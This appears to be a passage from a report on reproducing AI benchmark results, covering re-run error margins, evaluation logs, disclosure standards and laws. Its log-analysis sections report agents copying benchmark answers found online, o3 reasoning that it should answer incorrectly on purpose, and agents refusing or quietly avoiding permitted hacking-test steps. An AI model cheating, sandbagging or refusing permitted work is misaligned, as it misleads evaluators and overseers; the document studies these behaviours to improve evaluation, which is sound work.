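It advises evaluators to try a few questions, check that the results are broadly consistent with the developer's score, and investigate large discrepancies. This check catches a model that produces gibberish, but little else. The Network suggests two to five questions for early experiments. A properly working model with an 80% chance of answering each of five questions correctly gets at most three right about 26% of the time, so evaluators can learn almost nothing from a poor result on so few questions.

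A better check compares the same provider's answers at two different times. Suppose an outsider asks the model one question 100 times in March and 100 times in April, and the number of correct answers falls from 60 to 40. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so a fall of 20 points is unlikely to be chance. Questions that the model gets right about half the time work best, because a small change in the model's calculations shifts their success rates the most. But if the outsider tests 100 such questions this way, about five would move by 14 points or more even if nothing had changed, so the outsider should use a stricter threshold or look at all the questions together.

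This kind of test can show that the model's behavior changed but not why. The dates of a run can help explain the change, since outsiders can compare them with any faults or updates the provider later discloses. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ask researchers who use an API to report the date of access, and developers could also report the dates of their own tests.

### How close should two scores be?

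Since the answers will differ, the outsider needs to know how far chance alone can move the score. That depends on how consistently the model answers each question. If the model has a probability p of answering a question correctly, the variance of the result is p(1 − p). This is 0 for a question the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and it peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5.

Suppose the model always answers 340 of the 500 questions correctly, always fails 40 and has a 50% chance on the other 120. Its expected score is 340 + 60 = 400 correct answers, or 80%. The average variance within a question (the within-item variance) is 120 × 0.25 / 500 = 0.06. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the model's long-run average, is

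√(within-item variance / (questions × runs)) = √(0.06 / 500) ≈ 0.011

or 1.1 percentage points for one run. When two people each do one run, both scores vary, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 1.55 points. In 95% of cases the difference will be less than 1.96 times that, which is 3.0 points. If both do ten runs and average them, the margin shrinks by √10, to about 1 point.

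The assumed 0.06 is realistic. Yuan and colleagues also tested their four models on MATH500 with random sampling, averaging four runs on each of six set-ups. In BF16, these averages had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 points, or about 0.6 to 1.2 points for a single run.

### Why the usual formula gives a wider margin

Many people would calculate the standard error from the score alone, with the binomial formula:

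√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

That is 1.8 points, and it increases the margin between two single runs from 3.0 to 5.0 points. The formula assumes that the model has the same 80% chance of answering every question correctly, which isn't true of any question in the example. The variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 consists of 0.06 within questions and 0.10 between questions, and the 0.10 arises because some questions are easy for the model and others hard. The developer and the outsider use the same questions, so the differences between questions can't cause a difference between their scores.

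*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. Someone who wants to know how good the model is at mathematics should care about generalized accuracy. The wider margin is appropriate there, because the choice of 500 questions is a real source of error. Someone who re-runs a test should care about benchmark accuracy. Using data from 22 frontier models on three tests, the report shows that the usual formula makes the margin for benchmark accuracy far too wide.

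Two tests with the same score can therefore need different margins for a re-run. In NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. The models answered each table question more consistently, though the table questions varied more in difficulty. Re-runs of the table problems should therefore agree more closely, but readers couldn't tell that from the two scores.

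To find the right margin, an outsider needs per-question results from at least two runs. If the model has probability p of answering a question correctly, two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of the question's score. The within-item variance is therefore half the share of questions on which the two runs disagree. In the example, they would disagree on about 60 of the 500 questions, or 12%, which gives a variance of 0.06.

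The developer could instead publish only the overall score of each run, and the outsider could measure how much these scores vary, but this estimate would be less precise. From ten overall scores with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the outsider could conclude only that the true standard deviation lies between about 0.75 and 2.0. Question-by-question results from just two runs would usually give an estimate between 1.0 and 1.2.

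The table shows the 95% margins for the 500 questions. The last column uses the usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √500.

| Developer's runs | Outsider's runs | Margin for a re-run | Margin from the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 1 | 10 | 2.3 points | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 point | 4.0 points |

As the second row shows, if the developer did only one run, the margin stays above 2 points however many runs the outsider does. A developer that wants outsiders to be able to confirm its score precisely has to do several runs and publish how many.

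Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, in their guideline for social scientists, propose setting the margin in advance, for instance at two standard deviations around the reported average. For the 500 questions that would be 2.2 points, which is about right when an outsider compares one run with the developer's average of ten. When both sides have done only one run, about 16% of good re-runs would fail. When both have done ten, the margin is more than twice as wide as it should be. Setting the margin in advance is still a good idea because it stops either side from choosing it after seeing the result. Calculating it from the number of runs on each side would correct its width.

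### What a gap can and can't show

Suppose the outsider gets 78%. After one run each, the 2-point gap shows nothing. After ten runs each, the same gap is twice the margin and suggests that the two set-ups differed. A different output limit or a stricter grader could produce that gap, so the outsider can't conclude that the developer exaggerated. But if the outsider followed every published setting, the model report probably left something out.

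A gap within the margin doesn't prove that the set-ups matched. If an undisclosed setting lowers scores by 3 points on average, a comparison of two single runs will miss the effect about half the time.

Chance can also push a gap outside the margin. Even if all the settings are right, an outsider who re-runs 40 tests should expect about two gaps outside a 95% margin, so one or two are no cause for suspicion. Gaps that mostly run in the same direction are more informative. If single re-runs of ten tests like this one score an average of 1 point below the developer's results, each gap may be well within its margin, but the average gap is about twice its standard error of 0.5 points.

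Such a pattern could appear even with identical settings if the developer ran each test several times and published the best result. The best of five runs would average 1.3 points above the model's true score. An outsider couldn't detect this on one test, even with ten runs, because the margin is 2.3 points. The developer therefore has to state how many runs it did and how it chose the one it reported.

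All these margins assume that chance affects each question separately. If the provider serves a faulty configuration for an hour, the fault may spoil a hundred answers together, and the scores will vary more than the formula predicts. Atil and colleagues repeated the college mathematics task 20 times with each of two models and found that the scores did not follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that the factor of 1.96 relies on. Twenty runs are few for judging a distribution's shape, but spreading the runs over several days would make temporary faults easier to notice.

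Agents may need wider margins. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that agents frequently succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next under identical conditions. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times and want evaluators to publish each task's variance across runs. If an agent had an 80% chance of success on each of 500 tasks, all the variance would be within tasks, so the usual formula would be correct and two single runs could differ by 5 points.

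Results for each question can also reveal a difference in set-up when the overall scores are equal. Suppose the developer's and the outsider's scores are both exactly 80%. Any two of the developer's runs differ on about 60 questions, but the outsider's run differs from each of those runs on about 100. With identical set-ups, that number would rarely exceed 71 by chance, so the set-ups almost certainly differ.

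## What do full logs show that a list of settings cannot?

A list of settings describes the test a developer meant to run. A log, the stored record of a run, also shows what happened on each question. In the 500-question test, for example, the settings would include the output limit, and the log would show which answers reached it. Anyone with the log can check much of the developer's work without using the model, which helps if the model is expensive to run or the developer has withdrawn it.

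### Inside an Inspect log

Inspect writes a log every time it runs a test. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, each log has a header for the whole run and a record for each item.

| Part of the log | Contents |
|---|---|
| Task | Name, version, source file and arguments; the dataset's name, location and item identifiers |
| Model | Name, address of the service, and any models in other roles, such as grader |
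| Code | The git commit and the version of each software package |
| Settings | Generation settings such as temperature; attempts per item; limits on tokens, turns, time and cost |
| Results | Each metric, with the number of items completed and scored |
| Each item | Input, expected answer, messages, tool events, output, score, tokens used, errors, and any limit that stopped the attempt |

Inspect also records whether the working copy of the code was "dirty", meaning that it had changes the developer hadn't committed. If it was, an outsider who downloads the commit won't get exactly the code that ran, and the flag doesn't record what the changes were.

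The log also records events that nobody could have listed before the run, so a model report that gives only the starting settings would omit them. Inspect lets users change some settings, such as the time limit, while a test is running. The log keeps the original value and every change, along with who made it and when. It also records errors that led to a retry and any switch from the requested model to a fallback model.

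For an agent, the log of each test item lists in order the instructions, each command and its result, the final answer, and the grade. If a second model graded the answer, the log can also include that model's explanation.

Inspect's log files can reach several gigabytes, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. To save space, Inspect by default keeps the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that failed. The log still includes the messages for every item, but a developer that wants outsiders to see exactly what its software sent in every call has to switch on full logging before the run.

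### From a log to a new run

The command `inspect log export-config` reads a log and writes its configuration to a small text file, so outsiders don't have to copy the settings by hand. UK AISI's *inspect log* page says that users can pass this file to `inspect eval --run-config` to reproduce the run. A developer could publish the file even if it kept the rest of the log private.

The outsider still needs the task's code at the right commit, the same version of the questions and access to the model. If the developer tested a checkpoint through an internal address, the exported file will point to a service the public can't reach.

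### HELM, lm-eval and a shared format

HELM and lm-eval also save results item by item, in their own formats. HELM writes the run's configuration, the model's requests and responses, and the statistics for each item to separate files. lm-eval saves item records only if the user turns on an option. Each record contains the question, the exact prompt, the model's raw response, the answer that lm-eval extracted from it and the expected answer. For a multiple-choice test, the raw responses are the probabilities of the options, so after the run someone could apply a length adjustment like the one in the GLUT4 example. Inspect's records are better suited to evaluating agents because they also include tool calls and what the tools returned.

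Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, proposed a common format and wrote converters for all three harnesses. The main file covers one run:

- who ran the test, and whether that was the model's developer or someone else,
- which model they used and how they accessed it,
- the generation settings, and
- the results, including whether a higher number is better.

An optional second file has one line per item, with the prompt, output, expected answer and score. The format marks unknown settings as missing rather than filling in defaults, because an outsider could otherwise mistake the default temperature for the one the developer used.

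By May 2026, the project's database contained more than 200,000 results, many of them from papers and leaderboards. Averaged over the 31 source formats, only 23% of records gave the temperature, and only 23% gave the maximum number of tokens. Of all rows, 98% didn't give the platform the model ran on. Converting old results makes it easy to count these gaps but can't supply the missing information.

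OpenEval, a similar archive organised by question, has a good example of such a record. In it, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answers an item from WildBench, a test based on real user requests. The record includes the temperature of 0, the limit of 12,000 tokens and the reason the model stopped writing. It also includes the name of the grader, GPT-4o, and the checklist GPT-4o used to score the answer 0.78. An outsider could give the same answer and checklist to a different grader without contacting Google.

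In a 2023 *Science* article, *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell and colleagues called for item-by-item results, arguing that overall scores hide where a system succeeds and fails. The leaderboards of SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have since begun to release logs with their scores, and archives like OpenEval now exist. But *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* still made much the same argument in 2026, and said that evaluators routinely discard item-by-item results once they have computed the overall score.

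### Marking the answers again

An outsider can re-grade a run from its log without running the tested model again, so the model's randomness can't affect the result. If the grader is a model, the outsider should first repeat the original grading, because the grader's decisions may also vary between attempts.

Grading mistakes can be large. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, found that a scoring bug had understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on its HCAST tasks by 16%. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%. An outsider who repeated either test with the same faulty grader would have got the same wrong score.

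Re-grading is harder when the grader inspects the machine the agent worked on. An outsider can run the tests again if the log contains the agent's final code, but if it contains only the conversation, the files that determined the grade may be gone.

### Finding broken questions

Kirgis and colleagues also did their own log analysis, on the airline part of τ-Bench. In this customer-service test, an agent changes bookings for a simulated customer while following a written policy. They ran 13 models on its 50 tasks and measured how often a model succeeded in all five attempts at a task. The average was 20.8%.

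The logs showed that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. For instance, a tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed the price but not the cabin. Without the faulty tasks, the average rose to 40.0%.

These two averages imply that the faulty tasks were almost impossible to pass reliably. A score of 20.8% on all 50 tasks equals 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on the 25 without faults equals 10, so the faulty half added only about 0.4 tasks to the average model's score. Disclosing every setting wouldn't have exposed the problem, because a careful re-run would have produced the same misleading 20.8%.

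Whether some of the 25 tasks are faulty is a matter of judgment. A team at Amazon had independently flagged 24 tasks, of which 20 were on Kirgis and colleagues' list. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24, so both models raised more false alarms than the Amazon team. The models looked only at failed attempts, so this search could find unfairly hard tasks but not unfairly easy ones. The 40.0% figure is therefore probably somewhat too high.

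Outsiders can also find questions that may be flawed without reading transcripts, if they have many models' results on each question. For example, they can calculate the correlation between the models' scores on one question and their total scores on the others. Strong models should do better on a good question, so the correlation should be clearly positive. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports these correlations for 66 models on 567 MMLU questions. The correlation was 0.84 for one question but near zero or negative for some others. A negative value may mean that the answer key is wrong or the wording is ambiguous, which someone has to check by reading the question.

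The same paper found a less obvious fault in a test of basic deduction. A typical item says that wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the items by which models tended to get them right. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" ended up in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" in another. The answer should not have affected the grouping if the test measured only deduction, so the scores partly reflected which animal a model tended to name.

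### Better error bars

To calculate the margin for a re-run, an outsider needs to know how often two runs of the same model disagree on a question. If the developer made several attempts at each question, a single Inspect log is enough to work this out, because it numbers each attempt.

Item results from two models can also show whether one is really better. Suppose model A answers 400 of the 500 questions correctly and model B answers 385. From these scores alone, the 95% margin for the 3-point gap is about 5 points, so A's lead could easily be chance. The logs show that A alone was right on 30 questions and B alone on 15. On the other 455, both were right or both were wrong. The margin is then

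1.96 × √(30 + 15 − 15² / 500) / 500 ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 points, which is smaller than A's lead. The logs make the comparison more precise because most of the difficulty of the questions is common to both models and cancels out.

### Empty answers and refusals

Batzner and colleagues used item records to check HELM's published results. They reran three models on 14 tests and compared the scores question by question. On one reasoning test, HELM's records for EleutherAI's Pythia model contained only empty answers, all scored zero. In the new runs, Pythia produced answers, and some were correct. The empty answers were probably caused by a fault in the software that served the model, but a reader who saw only the original score would have blamed the model's reasoning.

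On another test, the two runs followed the same HELM recipe, but the order of the rows in the dataset had changed, so the recipe selected different questions. The published settings were correct and complete as far as anyone knew, and Batzner and colleagues found the mismatch only when they compared the questions.

Cut-off answers are easy to count in a log that records why each response ended. Refusals are harder to find because models word them in many ways. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a joint guide by UK AISI, METR, CAISI and others, shows how to look for them. Its example is Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, which the researchers ran ten times, for 400 attempts in total.

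The scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the transcripts, they found that the agent had declined steps as "too dangerous" or given up halfway. A search for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few of these cases but missed others. They then wrote a prompt that asked a language model to sort each transcript into one of four categories:

- no refusal,
- some refusal, but real progress on the task,
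- avoiding the task without openly refusing, and
- refusing throughout.

On 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled by hand, the language model was almost always right about whether the agent had refused. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.998 out of 1. It chose the right category out of four 99.0% of the time. Both scores rest on one person's labels. It's also unclear which model produced them, because Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the scanner but attribute the scores to Claude Sonnet 4.

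Refusals and failures caused by a badly prepared machine both count as failures in the score, but neither shows that the model lacks the skill. According to Kirgis and colleagues, researchers at Transluce raised performance on a hacking test by 10% by installing Python packages that the default set-up lacked. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that readers can't tell from a pass rate alone whether more engineering would let a model solve more tasks. A transcript full of "command not found" errors strongly suggests that it would.

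### Spotting cheating

Agents can also pass a test without doing the task. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor and colleagues introduced in 2025, runs agents on many tests and keeps their logs. According to Kirgis and colleagues, an analysis of those logs found that some web-browsing agents had located the test's dataset on Hugging Face, remarked in their reasoning that it was a benchmark for AI systems, and copied the answers. Another agent was supposed to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the scripts, but read the results from text files instead.

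The logs revealed problems in failed attempts too. In some of the evaluations, more than half of the failed tasks involved errors in using tools. Some customer-service agents charged or refunded customers more than twice the correct amount, an error that gets the same pass-or-fail score as a harmless one.

Outsiders can look for cheating by searching the tool calls for the test's name or for solutions published online. On software tests, they can check whether the agent read the project's later history, which contains the fix. Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading successful attempts that took suspiciously few steps. Outsiders can then count how many of the cheating attempts passed, since those that failed didn't inflate the score.

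Evaluators then have to decide how to count the attempts that passed, and their choice can greatly change the result. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model had cheated.

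Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks of the same length. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator excludes those three attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are beyond the agent's time horizon under the first rule but within it under the other two.

METR could have reported any of its three figures with the same list of settings. To check them, an outsider needs to know which runs METR classed as cheating and which rule it applied. The outsider also needs the transcripts, because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as cheating. Looking up a solution is probably cheating on a hacking challenge, but some research tasks are meant to be done by searching the web.

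### What a log leaves open

A log records one run, and an agent that cheats on a task in one run may solve it honestly in the next. Readers need logs from several runs to learn how often a behavior occurs.

Outsiders also need to know that the developer didn't publish only the log of its best run. Every entry in that log could be true even if the developer had left out other runs. Inspect gives each run an identifier and a start time, but these don't show how many other runs there were.

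Logs can also change after the run, sometimes for good reasons. Inspect has a command that excludes items, such as faulty questions, from the results of a finished run. Excluding 20 wrong answers from the 500-question test would raise the score from 80% to 83.3% (400 out of 480). Inspect keeps the earlier scores in the log, along with who made the change and why, so a reader can restore them. This protects against honest confusion more than fraud, because Inspect can convert its logs to plain text, which anyone can edit without leaving a trace. Proving that nobody has done so takes additional methods.

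Finally, the log may be missing the model's reasoning. A harness can store only what it receives, and providers of closed models may return a summary of the reasoning or nothing. The reasoning is sometimes the only evidence of what went wrong. In one test of OpenAI's o3 that Kirgis and colleagues cite, the model reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and "should intentionally answer incorrectly". Without that text, the log would contain only a wrong answer that looked like an ordinary mistake.

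## What do standards and laws ask developers to disclose?

Researchers and governments have written several lists of what evaluators should disclose about a run. Some cover what to publish, and others cover what to keep on file. Outsiders who want to re-run the 500-question test need published details, because a complete log on the developer's server doesn't help them.

Four finished documents cover most of the ground. STREAM, from McCaslin and colleagues, is a standard for the chemical and biological tests in model reports. Reuel and colleagues designed Evaluation Cards as a common record for published results of any kind. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its July 2026 best-practice document for third-party evaluators, who test other organisations' models. Canada, a member of the Network, published ISED's *What information should AI evaluators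 share?*, a blog post that applies to developers as well. (ISED is the government department for innovation, science and economic development.)

All four documents are voluntary. In the table, "required" means that an element is part of a document's stated minimum, and "recommended" means that the document advises it or provides a field for it. The Evaluation Cards column covers the fields that count towards reproducibility, plus the model's identity and the results for each item.

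| Element | STREAM | Evaluation Cards | Network | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Required, publish | Recommended, publish | Recommended, record | Required, publish |
| Safeguard state | Required, publish | Absent | Recommended, record | Absent |
| Harness version | Absent | Harness recommended for agentic tests, publish | Recommended, record | Absent |
| Settings | Required, publish | Recommended, publish | Recommended, record; publish reasoning effort | Required, publish |
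| Seeds | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Number of runs | Required, publish | Absent | Recommended, record | Absent |
| Logs | One example item and response, publish | Item records recommended, publish | Recommended, record | Absent |
| System fingerprint | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Outsiders lose little from the absence of seeds and fingerprints, since neither makes a re-run exact. A more serious omission is that none of the four documents requires a developer to publish which version of the harness software produced its score.

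### The model and its safeguards

STREAM is the strictest of the four about the model itself, because of its criteria for versions and safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues ask about safeguards because a model looks safer than it is if the developer reports results only for a version that refuses dangerous questions, and somebody may later get around the refusals.

STREAM is mainly meant to help readers judge claims about danger, and only three of the 28 questions in its checklist deal with how the developer set up the model. Others ask which result would have ruled out a dangerous capability, how human experts did on the same test, or whether anyone disagreed with the conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a highly detailed report may not allow replication, because the model version, the scaffold or the test may be private. A developer can therefore score well on STREAM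 with a result that nobody outside the company can repeat.

ISED's minimum disclosure includes the model's version and settings, such as temperature and the system and user prompts. The detail should be enough for others either to replicate the evaluation or to understand how it relates to their own use of the model. The second aim is much easier to meet. A one-paragraph description might be enough for a hospital to judge whether a test is relevant to its work, but an outsider trying to re-run the test might still have to guess half the settings.

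Evaluation Cards can obscure which version of a model was tested. Sources call the same model `gpt-4`, `gpt-4-0613` or "OpenAI GPT-4", and Reuel and colleagues map these names to stable identifiers so that a model's results end up in one place. This makes sense for a database of thousands of models, but `gpt-4` was an alias and `gpt-4-0613` was a snapshot, so anyone who sees only the merged name can't tell which one the evaluator requested. The card should keep the original name next to the standardised one.

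The cards also have a voluntary field for whether a model or test is maintained, deprecated or superseded. A developer that filled it in before withdrawing a model would at least warn outsiders that they have limited time to re-run the evaluations.

### Software and settings

Reuel and colleagues' reproducibility check mainly uses five fields: temperature, top-p, maximum tokens, the prompt template and the reasoning setting. At minimum, every result needs its temperature and maximum tokens, and agentic tests also need the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Seeds and hardware don't count towards this minimum.

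This minimum requires cards to name the harness only for agentic tests. ARC-AGI-3 is agentic, so readers could learn from the cards why Astra has two scores on it, 62.7% and 99.9%. The largest LLaMA model's MMLU scores with the original code and with lm-eval differ by 15 points, but the cards could omit the harness that explains this gap because MMLU isn't agentic.

Temperature is also a poor required field for the newest models, since users often can't set it. A card that omits it would presumably still count as incomplete, so "fixed by the provider" should be an acceptable entry.

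The checklist by McCaslin and colleagues asks developers to describe their elicitation techniques, the methods they used to get the model to show what it can do, "in sufficient detail", instead of listing parameters to report. This covers prompts and tools that a fixed list might miss, but people can disagree about how much detail is sufficient.

STREAM also requires developers to report the number of items, their format and the scoring method, which can reveal changes to a public test. For example, OpenAI's report on o3 included ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory procedures from the research organisation FutureHouse. OpenAI had turned the test's multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones to make it harder and more realistic. An outsider who downloaded the public version would have given o3 an easier test under the same name.

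Disclosure standards cover the grader better than the rest of the software. Under STREAM, a developer that grades answers with a model must identify the model, describe any modifications, explain the grading process, and state whether it compared the grades with those of people or other models. ISED asks for the grading model's version and prompt, or for the formula or code if a program does the scoring. With this information, an outsider could avoid most of the discrepancies that come from using a different grader.

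The Network covers the software most fully. It tells evaluators to record the commit hash of their code along with the prompt templates, inference settings and scoring configuration. It also recommends a three-part version number for the evaluation, whose parts track major design changes, additions or adjustments, and bug fixes, in that order. A commit hash can specify dozens of choices at once because the code contains the prompts, the tool limits and the rules for failed calls. However, outsiders can use the hash only if the code is public, and the Network tells evaluators only to keep a record.

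### Runs, logs and margins

STREAM is the only one of the four that requires developers to publish how many runs they did. It also calls for a measure of uncertainty. With both, an outsider can calculate a rough margin of error for a re-run.

ISED proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations but doesn't call for the number of runs. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. ISED describes this as the range to expect with a different set of similar questions, so it is too wide for a re-run with the same 100. An outsider who used the same kind of formula to compare two single runs would attribute a gap of up to about 10 points to chance. If the model were as consistent as the one in the 500-question example, that limit should be about 7 points.

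The US government's guidance, NIST AI 800-2, may still be a draft. CAISI released the initial public draft of these voluntary practices for automated tests of language models on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The government has since renamed the centre. Its landing page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, listed no final version in late November, but that is only weak evidence that none existed.

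In its draft, CAISI recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against overgeneralising from scores (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*). It also advises evaluators to document their protocol settings and to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". It lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice rather than an established one, but still goes further than the Network by suggesting that evaluators publish transcripts as well as keep them.

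Princeton University researchers who commented on the draft wanted firmer language. CAISI had presented the number of attempts per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers argued that repeated attempts should be a basic requirement. They also wanted CAISI to say that judging an agent's safety requires transcripts, because the score may not show how harmful a failure was. Their evidence came from more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models. They called their findings preliminary, but the argument for transcripts doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

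A second NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, July 2026), offers templates that could become the basis for a standard. AI 800-2, by contrast, is mainly for the technical staff who run evaluations.

The Network gives the most detailed advice on logs. It says evaluators should keep the model's inputs and outputs, its interactions with the test environment and, separately, the grading model's log. They should label each log by purpose, such as debugging or final run, and note how the runs relate to each other. They should also record which settings they tried and discarded, and why. If a developer kept these records for every run, an auditor could see whether a reported score of 80% came from the only final run or the best of five.

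The Network also advises evaluators who adjust prompts or settings to do so on different questions from those they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the score, though the tuning share can be smaller if the test is large enough. On the 500-question test, the suggested split would leave 100 to 150 questions for the score, and the margin between two single runs would grow from 3.0 points to between 5.5 and 6.8. An outsider would also need to know which questions were used for the score.

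### A short list or a full one

The main disagreement is whether to ask for a few elements that developers will actually disclose or for everything that a re-run requires. Reuel and colleagues chose the first. They reviewed 52 papers, extracted 730 recommendations about evaluation practice, and limited their cards to information likely to appear in published documents. Nobody has to complete every field, and readers can still compare what a partly filled card contains.

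Few evaluators used earlier checklists, which asked them to copy information by hand that was often already in a system card. Software fills in most of an Evaluation Card from existing databases and documents, so the developer has almost no extra work. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations, asking which information was essential and which was only helpful. Regulators and engineers may answer differently, so the cards come in separate versions for research and policy readers.

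McCaslin and colleagues also worry about workload, but they see a detailed standard as part of the solution. Developers write model reports to tight commercial schedules, often with several teams working on different tests. A clear list saves those teams from deciding what is essential, and STREAM comes with a three-page template. McCaslin and colleagues compare STREAM to reporting standards in other fields, such as the CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials. Medical journals, however, can refuse to publish a trial that doesn't follow the guidelines, whereas developers publish their own model reports.

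The two government documents don't settle what developers should disclose. ISED says that disclosure should be proportionate to a system's risks and potential impact, and warns that overly rigid standards could encourage gaming or limit innovation. The Network has a long list but doesn't settle which items evaluators with limited resources should prioritize.

A short list leaves much to guesswork. Reuel and colleagues' five main fields would settle the prompt, the temperature and the reasoning effort, which are three of the thirteen choices an outsider faces in the 500-question test. If the card also identified the right snapshot, nine choices would remain. If each had two options, there would be 512 possible versions of the test. Most would probably give similar scores, but an outsider couldn't know in advance which ones would not.

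A short list is still a good way to monitor reporting across thousands of models, because it quickly shows which basic facts are missing. But readers are misled if they take a complete card as evidence that outsiders could re-run the test. "Basic settings disclosed" would be a more accurate label than "reproducible".

With Inspect's export command, a developer could publish dozens of settings with about as much effort as two, and would be less likely to copy one incorrectly. Much of the case against a full list depends on the assumption that someone has to fill it in by hand.

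### What the law requires

The EU, California and New York have rules on what developers of frontier models must disclose about their tests, but none requires enough public disclosure for outsiders to re-run the tests. The rules concern severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, so they mostly don't cover the mathematics and coding scores in a launch announcement.

The EU has the strongest requirement. Its AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the score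 reflects the model and not a fault in the test, and external validity means the result holds outside test conditions.

The developer must give this evidence to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It can support a claim of reproducibility by giving the office its evaluation data, code and documentation without publishing them. The public may get a summary of the model report, but only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the developer can remove sensitive information. The Code serves what ISED calls "trusted actors", who may receive more sensitive details than the public under suitable controls.

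Even the AI Office doesn't automatically receive full logs. The Code calls for at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. Five samples can show what a test looks like, but they are a weak check on the grading. If the grader had marked 5% of the answers wrongly, five random samples would have about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of including at least one of those errors, so the office's power to ask for more samples matters more than the minimum.

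California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent of third-party involvement. The law doesn't list snapshots, harnesses or settings among the required disclosures. A developer may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the unredacted version for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but readers can't check for them by re-running the test from the published summary.

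New York's legislature came closest to requiring replicable evaluations by law. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The public would have had no right to see them. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, instead largely follows California's approach of requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries.

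## What do developers publish now?

Few published scores come with even the basic settings these lists ask for, and developers' own scores have the largest gaps. The broadest evidence comes from the database behind the Evaluation Cards, but it covers only what people and software have copied into it, so a full account of what developers have disclosed requires reading the model reports.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

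The database combines exports from HELM, lm-eval and Inspect with public leaderboards and direct contributions. In a June 2026 audit, Reuel and colleagues grouped its results into 50,461 combinations of model, test and metric. They checked each combination for the cards' minimum fields, which are temperature and maximum tokens, plus three more for agentic tests.

At least one of these fields was missing from 96.5% of the combinations, leaving 1,763 complete ones. The maximum number of tokens was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Batzner and colleagues reported that 23% of records had a temperature, but that figure is an average over source formats. It gives a small archive with good records as much weight as a huge leaderboard. None of the agentic combinations had an evaluation plan or limits. Even for GPT-5, which 19 organisations had reported on, only 11 of 213 results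 had both basic settings.

Reuel and colleagues also compared developers with independent testers on 180 model-test pairs that both had reported. On average, the independent testers' entries filled 16.6% of the basic fields, and the developers' entries filled 0.0%. Only the developer had reported 15.1% of results on agentic tests, compared with 0.8% on safety tests. The higher share on agentic tests is unfortunate for re-runs, because scaffolds and budgets can change agentic scores the most.

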